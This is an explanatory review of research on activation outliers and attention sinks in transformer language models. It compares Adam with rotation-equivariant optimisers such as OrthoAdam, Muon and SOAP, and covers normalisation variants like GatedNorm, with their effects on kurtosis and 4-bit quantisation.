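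Adam's step is −ηm/(√v + ε), where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Adam squares, takes roots and divides entry by entry, so rotating the gradients before computing the step generally gives a different result from rotating the step afterwards.

If two parameters have the gradient (3, 1), rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees turns it into (1.41, 2.83). On the first step, m equals the gradient and v equals its square (after a standard correction for starting both averages at zero), so Adam divides each entry by its own size and gets (1, 1) in both sets of coordinates. These are different updates, because (1, 1) in the rotated coordinates is (1.41, 0) in the original ones.

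| Optimiser | First step, original coordinates | First step in rotated coordinates, rotated back |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | −η(3, 1) | −η(3, 1) |
| Adam | −η(1, 1) | −η(1.41, 0) |

The loss function is the same in both cases, but Adam moves both parameters equally in one and only the first parameter in the other.

This shows that Adam can favour particular coordinates, but it doesn't explain why a few of them grow hundreds of times larger than the rest. Adam's step of (1, 1) is more even than the gradient. In Kaul and colleagues' models, the largest weights are the ones that act on the outlier coordinates, such as the weights through which attention and feed-forward layers write to them. Adam must therefore have given those weights unusually large updates during training. The reason is less clear, and *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci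 and colleagues, 2024) described the mechanisms behind outliers as largely unknown.

### How suspicion fell on Adam

Elhage and colleagues attributed the outliers to Adam after ruling out other explanations. In a typical layer of their 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the residual stream's 1,280 coordinates reached values above 6.

They first suspected LayerNorm. The model with a single normalisation scale learned just as well as the ordinary one, but its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed.

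The second possible cause was rounding. Computers usually store activations as 16- or 32-bit numbers, and adding a small number to a very large one loses some of the small number's digits. A network might therefore benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. Rotating a trained model barely changed its loss, which is evidence against this idea, but rounding could still affect the gradients during training. To check, the researchers trained two models with fixed random rotations between the layers and the residual stream.

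In the first model, every layer applied the same rotation when reading from the residual stream and undid it when writing back. The stream's kurtosis was almost exactly 3, but in the layers' own coordinates the activations looked as heavy-tailed as those of an ordinary model. In exact arithmetic, this model is an ordinary transformer viewed in different coordinates, so only rounding could have made it behave differently. The outliers stayed in the coordinates that the weight matrices use, which are also the coordinates in which Adam works.

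In the second model, every read and every write had a different rotation. The kurtosis of the residual stream was again about 3, but this time the layers' own coordinates had only slightly heavy tails, mostly in the early layers. Apparently a single layer has a small effect, and large outliers need many layers that share the same coordinates. The Adam explanation predicts this, because Adam has no common set of coordinates to favour when each layer has its own. Both models matched the ordinary one in loss.

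Elhage and colleagues considered their conclusion about Adam provisional. Adam was the strongest coordinate-dependent operation left after these tests, but they did not run an experiment that replaced it, and another mechanism they had not identified could still be involved.

### Replacing Adam with gradient descent

Kaul and colleagues replaced Adam with other optimisers, including RMSProp and stochastic gradient descent (SGD). They trained models of the GPT-2 design with 130 million parameters, softmax-1 and a single normalisation scale, and changed only the optimiser and its training schedule. RMSProp divides by the size of recent gradients, as Adam does, but does not average the gradients themselves. SGD is gradient descent on random batches of data. Because SGD learns slowly on language, they trained those models for eight times as long as the others, which they trained on about 5 billion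 tokens.

| Optimiser | Relative training length | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1 | 26.6 | 140 | 432 |
| RMSProp | 1 | 27.4 | 70.5 | 302 |
| SGD with momentum | 8 | 25.3 | 5.0 | 17.8 |
| SGD without momentum | 8 | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13.1 |

Both optimisers that rescale each parameter produced outliers, while both versions of SGD produced almost none. The rotation argument predicts this result, but SGD also learns more slowly than Adam, so the models trained with it might not have learned enough to develop outliers yet.

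This objection is reasonable for SGD without momentum. Its perplexity was by far the worst, so its kurtosis of 3.2 is weak evidence. But unfinished learning cannot explain the result for SGD with momentum, which reached a lower perplexity than Adam and still had a kurtosis of only 5.0. It also trained for eight times as many steps, which gave outliers more time to form.

A subtler version of the objection is that outliers depend on the size of the optimiser's steps as well as their direction. SGD lacks Adam's rescaling, so it may never give a parameter with small gradients a large update, in any coordinates. He and colleagues found that lowering Adam's learning rate also reduces outliers, although it leaves Adam just as dependent on the coordinates. In one of their settings, cutting the peak rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 reduced outliers without slowing learning.

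He and colleagues also compared the two optimisers on image classification with a simple fully connected network, a task that both learn at about the same speed. SGD again produced smaller outliers. This removes the difference in speed, but SGD still differs from Adam in two ways, because it does no rescaling and is unaffected by rotation of the coordinates. A better test would keep the rescaling and change only the coordinates in which it happens.

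### OrthoAdam

Kaul and colleagues designed OrthoAdam to combine Adam's speed with SGD's lack of outliers. It runs Adam in a random set of coordinates:

1. Before training, draw a random orthogonal matrix Q (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) for each group of parameters, such as a weight matrix, and keep it fixed.
2. At each step, compute the gradient g as usual and rotate it to ḡ = Qg.
3. Update Adam's two running averages from the rotated gradient: m becomes 0.9m + 0.1ḡ, and v becomes 0.999v + 0.001ḡ², where the square applies to each entry.
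4. Correct both averages for their start at zero and compute Adam's usual step, s̄ = m/(√v + ε).
5. Rotate the step back to s = Qᵀs̄ and change the parameters by −ηs.

If Q is a rotation by 45 degrees and the gradient is (3, 1), the first step is −η(1.41, 0), the same as in the example above. The model contains no rotations and runs like any other after training.

A literal Q for a whole 768 by 768 weight matrix, which has 589,824 entries, would need about 350 billion entries. The measured memory use is far too low for this, so the implementation must use a more compact kind of rotation.

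Kaul and colleagues motivate the method with a simplified activation vector with D coordinates. All contain normally distributed noise of size 1, and one also contains a large value α. If α equals D, the kurtosis is D − 4 + 12/D − 6/D², or about 764 for D = 768. A rotation can spread α evenly without changing the vector's length. Each coordinate then receives α/√D, or 27.7 here, and the kurtosis falls to 3. OrthoAdam rotates gradients, not activations, so the calculation illustrates the intended result but does not prove that the optimiser will achieve it.

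OrthoAdam replaces the parameters' own basis with a fixed random one, so it is not strictly rotation-equivariant. Once Q is fixed, rotating the parameters by R before training has the same effect as replacing Q with QR, which generally produces a different model. OrthoAdam is equivariant only in a weaker, statistical sense. If every rotation is equally likely to be chosen as Q, then QR is just as random as Q, and the original coordinates are no more likely to be favoured than any others. Because each weight matrix has a different Q, the layers also have no favoured coordinates in common, much as in the model Elhage and colleagues trained with independent rotations.

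### What OrthoAdam does, alone and with softmax-1

In the short tests above, OrthoAdam reached a perplexity of 26.8 and a kurtosis of 3.0, against 26.6 and 140 for Adam after the same number of steps. The perplexities are nearly equal, so slow learning cannot explain OrthoAdam's lower kurtosis. OrthoAdam rescales each entry just as Adam does, so the coordinates in which the rescaling happens must matter. These results are better evidence for the rotation argument than the SGD runs are.

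For their main experiments, Kaul and colleagues trained models with up to 1.4 billion parameters on 21 to 126 billion tokens of web text.

| Model | Change | Perplexity | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, 60M | None | 31.9 | 314 | 78 |
| GPT-2 design, 60M | OrthoAdam | 32.4 | 261 | 10.6 |
| GPT-2 design, 60M | OrthoAdam and softmax-1 | 31.8 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
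| GPT-2 design, 130M | None | 22.9 | 515 | 142 |
| GPT-2 design, 130M | OrthoAdam | 23.1 | 446 | 20.2 |
| GPT-2 design, 130M | OrthoAdam and softmax-1 | 22.8 | 10.1 | 7.3 |
| GPT-2 design, 350M | None | 16.4 | 820 | 162 |
| GPT-2 design, 350M | OrthoAdam and softmax-1 | 16.3 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| GPT-2 design, 1.4B | None | 13.4 | 1,657 | 352 |
| GPT-2 design, 1.4B | OrthoAdam and softmax-1 | 13.3 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
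| Llama 2 design, 130M | None | 17.4 | 435 | 170 |
| Llama 2 design, 130M | OrthoAdam | 17.4 | 436 | 170 |
| Llama 2 design, 130M | OrthoAdam and softmax-1 | 17.3 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

In the largest model, making both changes reduced the first token's kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 and its average largest activation from about 56,800 to 182. The share of token-head combinations in which the first token received the most attention fell from 65% to 3.3%. The changes also made the model much easier to compress. Storing the weights in 4 bits raised the ordinary model's perplexity from 13.4 to about 3,580, but the changed model's only from 13.3 to 13.6. Kaul and colleagues report only the combination at the two largest sizes, though, so it is unclear how much each change contributes there.

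In the smaller GPT-2 models, changing the optimiser and changing the softmax had separate effects, but the Llama 2 model does not follow this pattern. Neither change alone reduced the kurtosis of its tokens after the first, but together they reduced it to 6.9. In this model at least, the effects of the optimiser and the softmax depend on each other, contrary to Kaul and colleagues' conclusion that sinks and outliers are unrelated.

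OrthoAdam also depends on the normalisation layers. In shorter runs of the 130-million-parameter GPT-2 model, all with softmax-1, Kaul and colleagues varied both.

| Normalisation | Kurtosis with Adam | Kurtosis with OrthoAdam |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm, one scale for all coordinates | 140 | 3.0 |
| RMSNorm, one scale per coordinate | 230 | 381 |
| LayerNorm | 245 | 188 |

OrthoAdam barely helped, or even made the outliers worse, when the model had a separate scale for each coordinate. These scales give the coordinates individual roles within the network, and rotating the gradient does not remove those roles. The LayerNorm test by Elhage and colleagues removed the separate scales but kept Adam, and the outliers remained. In these models, Adam and the separate scales both depend on the coordinates, and either is enough to produce outliers.

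OrthoAdam adds modest overhead. Combined with softmax-1, it slowed training by 14% at 60 million parameters, 20% at 130 million and 9% at 350 million. The 1.4-billion-parameter model trained slightly faster, at 1.1 steps per second instead of 1.0, but this is probably measurement noise because the extra rotations cannot save time. Memory use rose by 1.5% to 5%.

### Optimisers that act on whole matrices

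Adam treats a weight matrix as a list of unrelated numbers. Some newer optimisers, designed mainly to speed up training, use its matrix structure and are rotation-equivariant as a result.

Shampoo keeps two running sums, L of GGᵀ and S of GᵀG, where G is the gradient of a weight matrix. L describes how the rows of the gradient vary together, and S does the same for the columns. The update is L^(−1/4) G S^(−1/4), which shrinks the gradient in directions where gradients have been large and enlarges it where they have been small. If we rotate the matrix's outputs by A and its inputs by B, then G becomes AGBᵀ and the update becomes A L^(−1/4) G S^(−1/4) Bᵀ, which is the old update rotated in the same way. A rotation of the residual stream is this kind of change, so Shampoo treats none of the stream's coordinates specially.

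SOAP combines Shampoo with Adam. It finds the eigenvectors of L and S, the directions along which the gradients vary independently, rotates the gradient into those directions, runs AdamW there and rotates the result back. He and colleagues explain that Shampoo amounts to the same procedure with AdaFactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam, in place of AdamW. SOAP therefore resembles OrthoAdam, except that it derives its rotation from the gradients instead of using a fixed random one. If we rotate the parameters, SOAP's directions rotate with them.

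Muon is simpler. Any matrix M can be written as UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U and of V are perpendicular unit vectors and Σ is a diagonal matrix of non-negative numbers, the singular values. Muon takes the running average of the gradients as M and, as *Musec* (2026) describes it, replaces all the nonzero singular values with 1. So the update is UVᵀ, which has the same size in every direction where M is nonzero. Muon approximates UVᵀ with a few rounds of matrix multiplication because computing the singular values exactly would be too slow.

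A small example shows how Muon differs from Adam. Rotating the inputs and outputs of the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) by 45 degrees gives the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Muon turns both into the identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which the rotation leaves unchanged. Adam's first step also turns the original matrix into the identity, but it turns the rotated one into a matrix of ones. The matrix of ones has only one nonzero singular value, so Adam has lost the other direction.

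Muon is also a special case of Shampoo. If Shampoo uses only the current gradient G = UΣVᵀ, then L^(−1/4) is UΣ^(−1/2)Uᵀ and S^(−1/4) is VΣ^(−1/2)Vᵀ. The singular values cancel, so the update is UVᵀ.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, found large practical differences between the optimisers on a cluster of Google's TPU chips. Shampoo processed tokens at 75.5% of Adam's speed and needed about three times as much memory as Adam. SOAP needed nearly as much memory as Shampoo and took at least three hours to compile. Muon ran at 97.9% of Adam's speed and used a third less memory than Adam, because it stores one running average per weight instead of two.

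### SOAP and Shampoo compared with Adam

He and colleagues compared AdamW with its rotated counterpart, SOAP, and AdaFactor with a rotated, Shampoo-like version, using 130-million-parameter models trained on computer code. The normalisation layers had no learned scales, so the optimiser was the main remaining source of coordinate dependence. In both pairs, the rotated optimiser produced much smaller outliers. It also learned faster per step, so slower learning cannot explain the smaller outliers.

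In a second test, the researchers trained versions of OPT-125M with ordinary attention and with the gated attention of Bondarenko and colleagues, on about 12 billion tokens of books and Wikipedia. Their measure of kurtosis differs from the others in this literature. They first compute the root mean square of each coordinate over all inputs, then divide the average fourth power of these values by the square of their average second power. The result is 1 when all coordinates are equally large and close to d, the number of coordinates, when one is much larger than the rest.

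| Attention | Optimiser | Kurtosis | Perplexity | Perplexity at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | AdamW, ε = 10⁻⁸ | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 |
| Ordinary | AdamW, ε = 10⁻⁵ | 43.6 | 15.19 | 216.2 |
| Ordinary | SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.4 |
| Gated | AdamW, ε = 10⁻⁸ | 28.8 | 14.99 | 17.0 |
| Gated | AdamW, ε = 10⁻⁵ | 16.0 | 14.78 | 15.5 |
| Gated | SOAP | 16.7 | 14.65 | 15.6 |

With ordinary attention, SOAP improved perplexity and cut kurtosis by more than 90%, to 5.1, which is still well above the minimum of 1. With gates, SOAP lowered kurtosis only from 28.8 to 16.7. He and colleagues do not explain why the combination did worse than SOAP alone, even though each remedy works separately.

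The rows with a larger ε test how much Adam's rescaling contributes. A larger ε reduces the boost that Adam gives to parameters with small gradients. Suppose a parameter's typical gradient is 10⁻⁶. With ε = 10⁻⁸, Adam divides it by 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ and takes 99% of a full step. With ε = 10⁻⁵, it divides by 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ and takes 9% of a full step. In a 7-billion-parameter model, raising ε cut peak kurtosis from over 600 to under 10, but the model learned much more slowly. In the small OPT model with ordinary attention, it reduced kurtosis by less than a third and made the 8-bit version worse.

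These experiments suggest that large outliers need both large steps and a dependence on the coordinates. A mathematical analysis by He and colleagues supports this. They split the change in kurtosis at each training step into terms proportional to the learning rate, to its square and to higher powers. The squared and higher-power terms account for most of the increase. Halving the learning rate cuts a squared term to a quarter, which would explain why slightly smaller steps can make a large difference.

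He and colleagues think extreme outliers arise from Adam-like rescaling combined with normalisation before each layer, rather than from the optimiser alone, because removing the normalisation layers also reduced outliers under AdamW.

### Outlier-Safe Pre-Training

Park and colleagues applied these ideas at a scale closer to that of commercial models. They used a three-part recipe called Outlier-Safe Pre-Training to train a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens.

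The first part is Muon, which trains most of the weight matrices. The second is a normalisation layer that computes γx/‖x‖, where γ is a single learned scale and ‖x‖ is the length of the activation vector x. The scale is learned because one fixed scale made activations too small early in training, which slowed learning, and another made training unstable later.

The third part deals with the embeddings, the table that gives each token its starting vector in the residual stream. Park and colleagues kept Adam for the embeddings because using Muon there would slow training by a further 6%. But the table's columns are the coordinates of the residual stream, so Adam could bring the outliers back. To prevent this, the researchers inserted a learned square matrix after the embeddings and another before the output layer. These matrices separate Adam's favoured coordinates from those of the residual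 stream, much as in the rotation experiments of Elhage and colleagues. After training, the extra matrices can be multiplied into the neighbouring ones, so the finished model has the standard architecture.

Park and colleagues trained versions of the model on 100 billion tokens to find out what each part contributes. They report excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, so that a normal distribution has a value of 0. Two versions combine Muon with only one of the other changes. Going by the order in which they list the changes, the version with the single scale has an excess kurtosis of 67, and the version with the extra matrices has 703.

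| Training | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity | Perplexity with 4-bit weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,819 | 11.4 | About 100,000 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575 | 11.4 | 934 |
| Muon for the embeddings too | 361 | 11.7 | About 1,000,000 |
| Muon and single scale (probable) | 67 | 11.2 | 43.3 |
| Muon and extra matrices (probable) | 703 | 12.3 | 99.7 |
| All three parts | 0.04 | 11.2 | 19.4 |

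Muon alone reduced excess kurtosis by only 13%. This doesn't rule out the Adam explanation, because a standard Muon run still trains several kinds of parameter with AdamW. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) lists the parameters normally trained this way as the embeddings, the normalisation scales, the output layer and all other one-dimensional parameters. Most of these act directly on individual coordinates of the residual stream, which is where Adam can do the most harm according to the rotation argument. A standard Muon run also keeps the separate normalisation scales.

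If the labels are right, the single scale is the most effective addition, and the extra matrices remove the remaining outliers. This is consistent with OrthoAdam's failure in models with a separate scale for each coordinate. It also means that the 0.04 cannot be attributed to Muon alone. No version combined Adam with the two architectural changes, so the table does not show how many outliers those changes would have removed without Muon. Experiments by Elhage and colleagues and by Kaul and colleagues suggest that a single scale is not enough under Adam, but neither group tested the extra matrices.

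Kurtosis is also an imperfect predictor of how well a model performs after compression. The version that also used Muon for the embeddings had less than a quarter of the excess kurtosis of the version that used Adam for them, but its perplexity after 4-bit compression was about a thousand times higher.

According to Park and colleagues, the model trained on 1 trillion tokens never developed outliers. In 4-bit form, it averaged 35.7% on ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5% for a model trained with Adam. Training took about 2% longer than with Adam.

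The outlier-free model still has attention sinks. Its heads concentrate attention on particular tokens by giving them high positive scores, but no massive activations appear. Park and colleagues take this as evidence against Bondarenko and colleagues' claim that the need for no-ops produces outliers. The result shows that ordinary softmax can form sinks without outlier coordinates, as Qiu and colleagues' work on a value gate had already suggested. Sinks may still contribute to outliers in a model where Adam or separate normalisation scales already favour some coordinates.

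The result also differs from that of Kaul and colleagues, whose 130-million-parameter GPT-2 model with ordinary softmax still had a kurtosis of 446 at the first token when trained with OrthoAdam. One possible reason is that Muon is rotation-equivariant for weight matrices, whereas OrthoAdam only replaces one basis with another. Another is that the two groups averaged differently, since an average over all tokens can hide an extreme value at the first. The reported absence of massive activations makes this explanation less likely.

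### Muon-trained models in 2026

Muon is already used to train large models. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes that a variant called MuonClip trained Kimi K2, a language model with 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. A model trained with Muon may still have outliers, because standard practice is to use Adam for the embeddings and biases.

*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) compared the two optimisers on the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium. Averaged across layers, Muon produced activations with a higher effective rank, which measures how evenly the variation is spread across directions. Rotating the activations does not change their effective rank, so a model could improve on this measure and still have large values in a few coordinates.

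*Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) measured the kurtosis of individual activation coordinates in models fine-tuned with either Muon or Adam. Muon gave lower kurtosis on four of eight benchmarks, Adam gave slightly lower kurtosis on two, and the other two were nearly tied. One would expect such small differences if the outliers had formed before fine-tuning. He et al. point out that SGD, SOAP and similar methods act while a model is forming its activations. The rotation argument doesn't imply that a rotation-equivariant optimiser would remove existing outliers, because such an optimiser has no preference for or against concentrating activations in individual coordinates.

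## The view that outliers do useful work through normalisation layers

In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu and colleagues argue that outliers have a function, whereas the no-op and Adam explanations both treat them as side effects. A normalisation layer divides every coordinate by a number that depends on all of them, so one very large coordinate makes all the others smaller. A model can therefore rescale the other coordinates by changing that one. If this is right, suppressing outliers should harm training unless the model has another way to rescale them.

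### How one coordinate can turn down the rest

Suppose a vector has 2,048 coordinates, as in Qiu and colleagues' models, and all but one outlier have size 1. The table shows how RMSNorm changes this vector as the outlier grows.

| Outlier | Root mean square | Other coordinates after RMSNorm | Outlier after RMSNorm | Outlier after a learned scale of 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.004 |
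| 10 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 9.8 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 2.43 | 0.41 | 41.2 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 22.1 | 0.045 | 45.2 | 0.18 |

The outlier controls how much RMSNorm shrinks the other coordinates. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 makes them about 22 times smaller. RMSNorm alone doesn't shrink the vector as a whole, though, because the outlier takes up the length that the others lose. To shrink the whole vector, the model also has to discard the outlier after the division, which the learned scales can do. In a mixture-of-experts model with 24.6 billion parameters, Qiu and colleagues found that most of the scales stayed close to 1, but the scale for coordinate 304, the model's outlier dimension, fell as low as 0.004.

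They also show that the root mean square of the output is at most λ√((1 − r²) + ε²r²), where r is the outlier's share of the vector's length, λ is the largest learned scale and ελ is an upper limit on the outlier's own scale. For the outlier of 100 in the table, r is 0.91, and the limit with ε = 0.004 is 0.41λ. With ε = 1 the limit is λ for any r, so the control works only if the outlier's own scale is small.

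An attention sink has a similar effect in softmax, because it takes weight from the other tokens and adds little to the output. Qiu and colleagues therefore call outlier dimensions "residual sinks" and the shared mechanism "outlier-driven rescaling".

It isn't clear why a model would learn an outlier that scales down every token by nearly the same amount, since smaller weights could do the same. One possible reason is that a constant outlier lets differences in overall magnitude between tokens pass through the normalisation layer. RMSNorm normally removes these differences, because doubling every coordinate leaves its output unchanged. But with an outlier fixed at 1,000, doubling the other coordinates from 1 to 2 raises their normalised values from 0.045 to 0.090. Qiu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they leave open why training would need rescaling at all.

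### Clipping outliers and removing normalisation

Qiu and colleagues tested the idea on 2-billion-parameter models trained on 120 billion tokens. Some used ordinary attention, and others used gated attention, which already removes most sinks and massive activations, so that mainly the outlier dimensions remained.

They suppressed outliers in three ways. The most direct was to clip the residual stream at a fixed threshold throughout training. Another was to replace RMSNorm with Dynamic Tanh (DyT), which computes γ·tanh(αx) + β separately for each coordinate, so that no coordinate can affect another. The mildest was to replace the swish function in the feed-forward layers with a sigmoid. Most current models use SwiGLU, which applies two linear maps to the input, passes one result through swish, x·σ(x), and multiplies it by the other. Swish has no upper limit, so a sigmoid, which stays between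 0 and 1, makes large outputs harder to produce.

| Attention | Change | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Ordinary | Clip at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Ordinary | Clip at 100 or at 10 | Training diverged | None |
| Ordinary | DyT | 73 | 2.216 |
| Ordinary | Sigmoid feed-forward layers | 1,300 | 1.975 |
| Gated | None | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated | Clip at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.958 |
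| Gated | Clip at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated | DyT | 32 | 2.041 |
| Gated | Sigmoid feed-forward layers | 800 | 1.955 |

A difference of 0.01 in loss corresponds to about 1% in perplexity. With ordinary attention, every form of suppression raised the loss or stopped training. With gated attention, even clipping at 10 raised the loss by only 0.003. Outliers therefore seem to be needed mostly in attention, where the gate replaces them. The remaining increases in loss from clipping are so small that only repeated runs could confirm them.

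The result for DyT is less convincing than the size of the gap suggests. With ordinary attention, DyT trained successfully only at a peak learning rate of 0.0005, while the model with RMSNorm used 0.0043. A learning rate almost nine times lower could account for much of the higher loss.

### Moving outliers into parameters, or replacing them with a gate

If outliers exist to rescale other activations, a model with another way to rescale those activations should stop producing outliers. Qiu and colleagues tried two additions to RMSNorm.

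PreAffineRMSNorm multiplies each coordinate by a learned number before normalising:

PreAffineRMSNorm(x) = RMSNorm(λ₁ ⊙ x).

The layer still applies the usual learned scale after the division. In one trained model, the layer multiplied coordinate 1326 by 7.19 before the division and by 0.06 after it. A value of 100 in the residual stream therefore counts as 719 in the root mean square, and the layer then suppresses it. The coordinate can still control the size of the layer's other outputs, but part of its large value now comes from a parameter.

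In the 2-billion-parameter model with gated attention, PreAffineRMSNorm cut the largest activation from 2,800 to 640 and the loss from 1.957 to 1.954. In the 24.6-billion-parameter model, the largest activation fell from 1,960 to 988, and no coordinate was persistently larger than the rest. Outliers still grew sharply during the first 10% of training, then shrank. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the model relies on large activations until λ₁ has grown enough to replace them.

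Their other addition, GatedNorm, provides rescaling directly. It takes the output y of RMSNorm, compresses it to 16 numbers, expands these to one gate per coordinate, and multiplies:

y′ = σ(W_up·swish(W_down·y)) ⊙ y.

This adds 3.7 million parameters, about 0.2% of the 2-billion-parameter model, and slows the model by about 5%. The largest activation fell from 2,800 to 430 and the loss from 1.957 to 1.951. Extreme learned scales also disappeared, and the scale furthest from 1 was 0.73.

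A gate with one value for the whole vector is the most useful comparison, because it only controls the vector's overall scale, as an outlier does. This gate reduced outliers about as much as separate gates did, but left the loss close to that of the model without it. Providing another way to control the overall scale is apparently enough to remove the outliers, while the improvement in loss comes from the finer control of separate gates.

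GatedNorm also improved the results of changes that had done badly alone. In models with gated attention, adding a gate after DyT cut its disadvantage from 0.084 to 0.018. With GatedNorm, sigmoid feed-forward layers had a slightly lower loss than SwiGLU (1.948 against 1.951), and their largest activation was only 280. The sigmoid version may therefore have done worse originally because it couldn't produce large enough outliers.

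At the larger scale, Qiu and colleagues trained three versions of the 24.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. All had gated attention, and most of their attention layers were linear, which replaces softmax with a running summary of earlier tokens. GatedNorm reached the lowest training loss. The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks, at 16 bits and after reducing both weights and activations to 4 bits. SmoothQuant shifts large values from activations to weights before quantisation.

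| Normalisation | 16 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits with SmoothQuant |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | 52.71 | 50.89 | 51.23 |
| PreAffineRMSNorm | 52.99 | 49.84 | 50.23 |
| GatedNorm | 54.79 | 53.43 | 53.56 |

GatedNorm scored highest throughout, but more than a third of its gain at 16 bits came from the MATH benchmark, where accuracy rose from 53.9% to 62.7%. PreAffineRMSNorm lost the most from quantisation, even though it had halved the largest activation. It still creates large values, but inside the normalisation layer, when it multiplies x by λ₁.

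### How feed-forward layers create massive activations

Sun and colleagues' *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* also finds that massive activations work through normalisation, but concludes that models do not need them. In its account, a feed-forward layer amplifies certain tokens, normalisation makes those tokens nearly identical, and attention heads use them as sinks.

The amplification comes from SwiGLU. For the affected tokens, swish leaves its input almost unchanged, so the layer roughly multiplies the outputs of two linear maps. In the units that feed the extreme coordinates, the two maps' weights point in nearly the same direction, so the product grows roughly as the square of the input's component in that direction. A feed-forward layer near the end of the network cancels the extreme values by adding values of similar size and opposite sign.

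The first token triggers this amplification because it can attend only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same linear map to it in every text, and this map can move it towards the amplified direction. In seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of vocabulary tokens produced massive activations when placed first, but rarely did elsewhere. Full stops and line breaks can also trigger the amplification because they attend mostly to themselves in many early-layer heads.

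Normalisation then removes nearly everything that distinguishes these tokens. In Llama 2 7B, a massive activation of about 2,600 raises the root mean square to at least 41, which reduces the median value from 0.2 to 0.005 or less. Only the few extreme coordinates remain large, and their ratios barely change from token to token. The affected tokens have varied vectors before the amplifying layer, but their cosine similarities approach 1 after it.

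A head computes a token's key from this normalised vector, so the keys of all such tokens lie in a space of only one or two dimensions. The head can learn queries that point towards that fixed space and give these tokens a high score in any text. Sun and colleagues describe massive activations as implicit parameters because they provide the same vector whatever the text contains. This is an extreme case of outliers shrinking a token's other dimensions through normalisation, with the token's ordinary content reduced almost to zero.

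### Massive activations without sinks, and sinks without massive activations

Sun and colleagues tested whether models need either phenomenon by training variants of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model on 100 billion tokens. They counted a head as having a sink if some token in the first half of a 64-token text received more than 30% of the head's attention on average.

| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
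|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra RMSNorm on each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DyT instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Attention gate for each coordinate | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Loss computed only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Heads with 8 dimensions instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |

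The three changes to normalisation removed most of the massive activations, but the model still used the first token as a sink by some other means. An RMSNorm on a block's output limits how much the block can add to the residual stream, so one layer can no longer add values in the thousands. With DyT, a large coordinate cannot suppress the others, which removes the benefit of making it large.

Training only on predictions with at least about 1,000 tokens of context had the opposite effect, making sinks much rarer while the largest activation grew tenfold. Sun and colleagues infer that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby text by giving them somewhere to put attention that would otherwise go to distant tokens. Gates that varied with the input removed both the sinks and the large activations. As in the earlier tests of gated attention, a gate that was the same for every input did not,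 leaving 42.2% of heads with a sink and a largest activation of 1,922.

Other variants show that SwiGLU makes massive activations larger but is not necessary for them. A model with more attention layers in place of its feed-forward layers still had a largest activation of 637, and sinks in 73.9% of heads. Its massive activations built up gradually over many layers instead of appearing in one.

These results conflict with the strongest form of the rescaling view. DyT suppressed outliers without a gate to replace them, and perplexity did not rise, whereas Qiu and colleagues had seen much worse performance. The learning rate may explain the difference. Sun and colleagues trained both their DyT model and their ordinary model at a peak rate of 0.0003, below the 0.0005 at which Qiu's version converged. Rescaling may therefore matter mainly for stable training at high learning rates. The two groups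 also measured different things. Sun's group reports only the largest activation, which is weak evidence about outlier dimensions, and the sinks that survived under DyT could still rescale the output of attention.

### Transformers without normalisation layers

He et al. had earlier tested which part of normalisation produces outliers by training models with LayerNorm, RMSNorm and RMSNorm without learned scales. They also tried normalising after each addition to the residual stream instead of before each block. Outliers formed in every case. The model without learned scales had the highest kurtosis, so unusual scales and biases, which mark the outlier dimensions in BERT, cannot be the root cause of outliers. This is compatible with the rescaling view, because the next weight matrix can discard an outlier just as a small learned scale does.

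They then removed normalisation from the residual stream altogether. Their Outlier Protected block makes three changes to replace its benefits:

1. It multiplies each layer's contribution to the residual stream by a number below 1, roughly in proportion to 1/√depth, to keep activations in a workable range at the start of training.
2. It controls the attention scores, usually by normalising the queries and keys. Otherwise the scores can grow until each token attends to only one other, a failure known as entropy collapse.
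3. Optionally, it rescales the input to the feed-forward layer's nonlinear function.

Models with the block had about the same perplexity as ordinary models, at 18.9 against 19.1 with 100 million parameters, 16.2 for both with 320 million and 13.9 for both with 1.2 billion. On He and colleagues' kurtosis measure, which has a minimum of 1, the 1.2-billion-parameter model with the block peaked at about 20, while one layer of the ordinary model exceeded 1,000. At 7 billion parameters, the model with the block stayed below 10, while the ordinary model exceeded 600. The two 7-billion-parameter models had the same loss, though they were trained on only 6 billion tokens. The 1.2-billion-parameter model with the block also nearly matched the ordinary model's loss when trained on 90 billion tokens.

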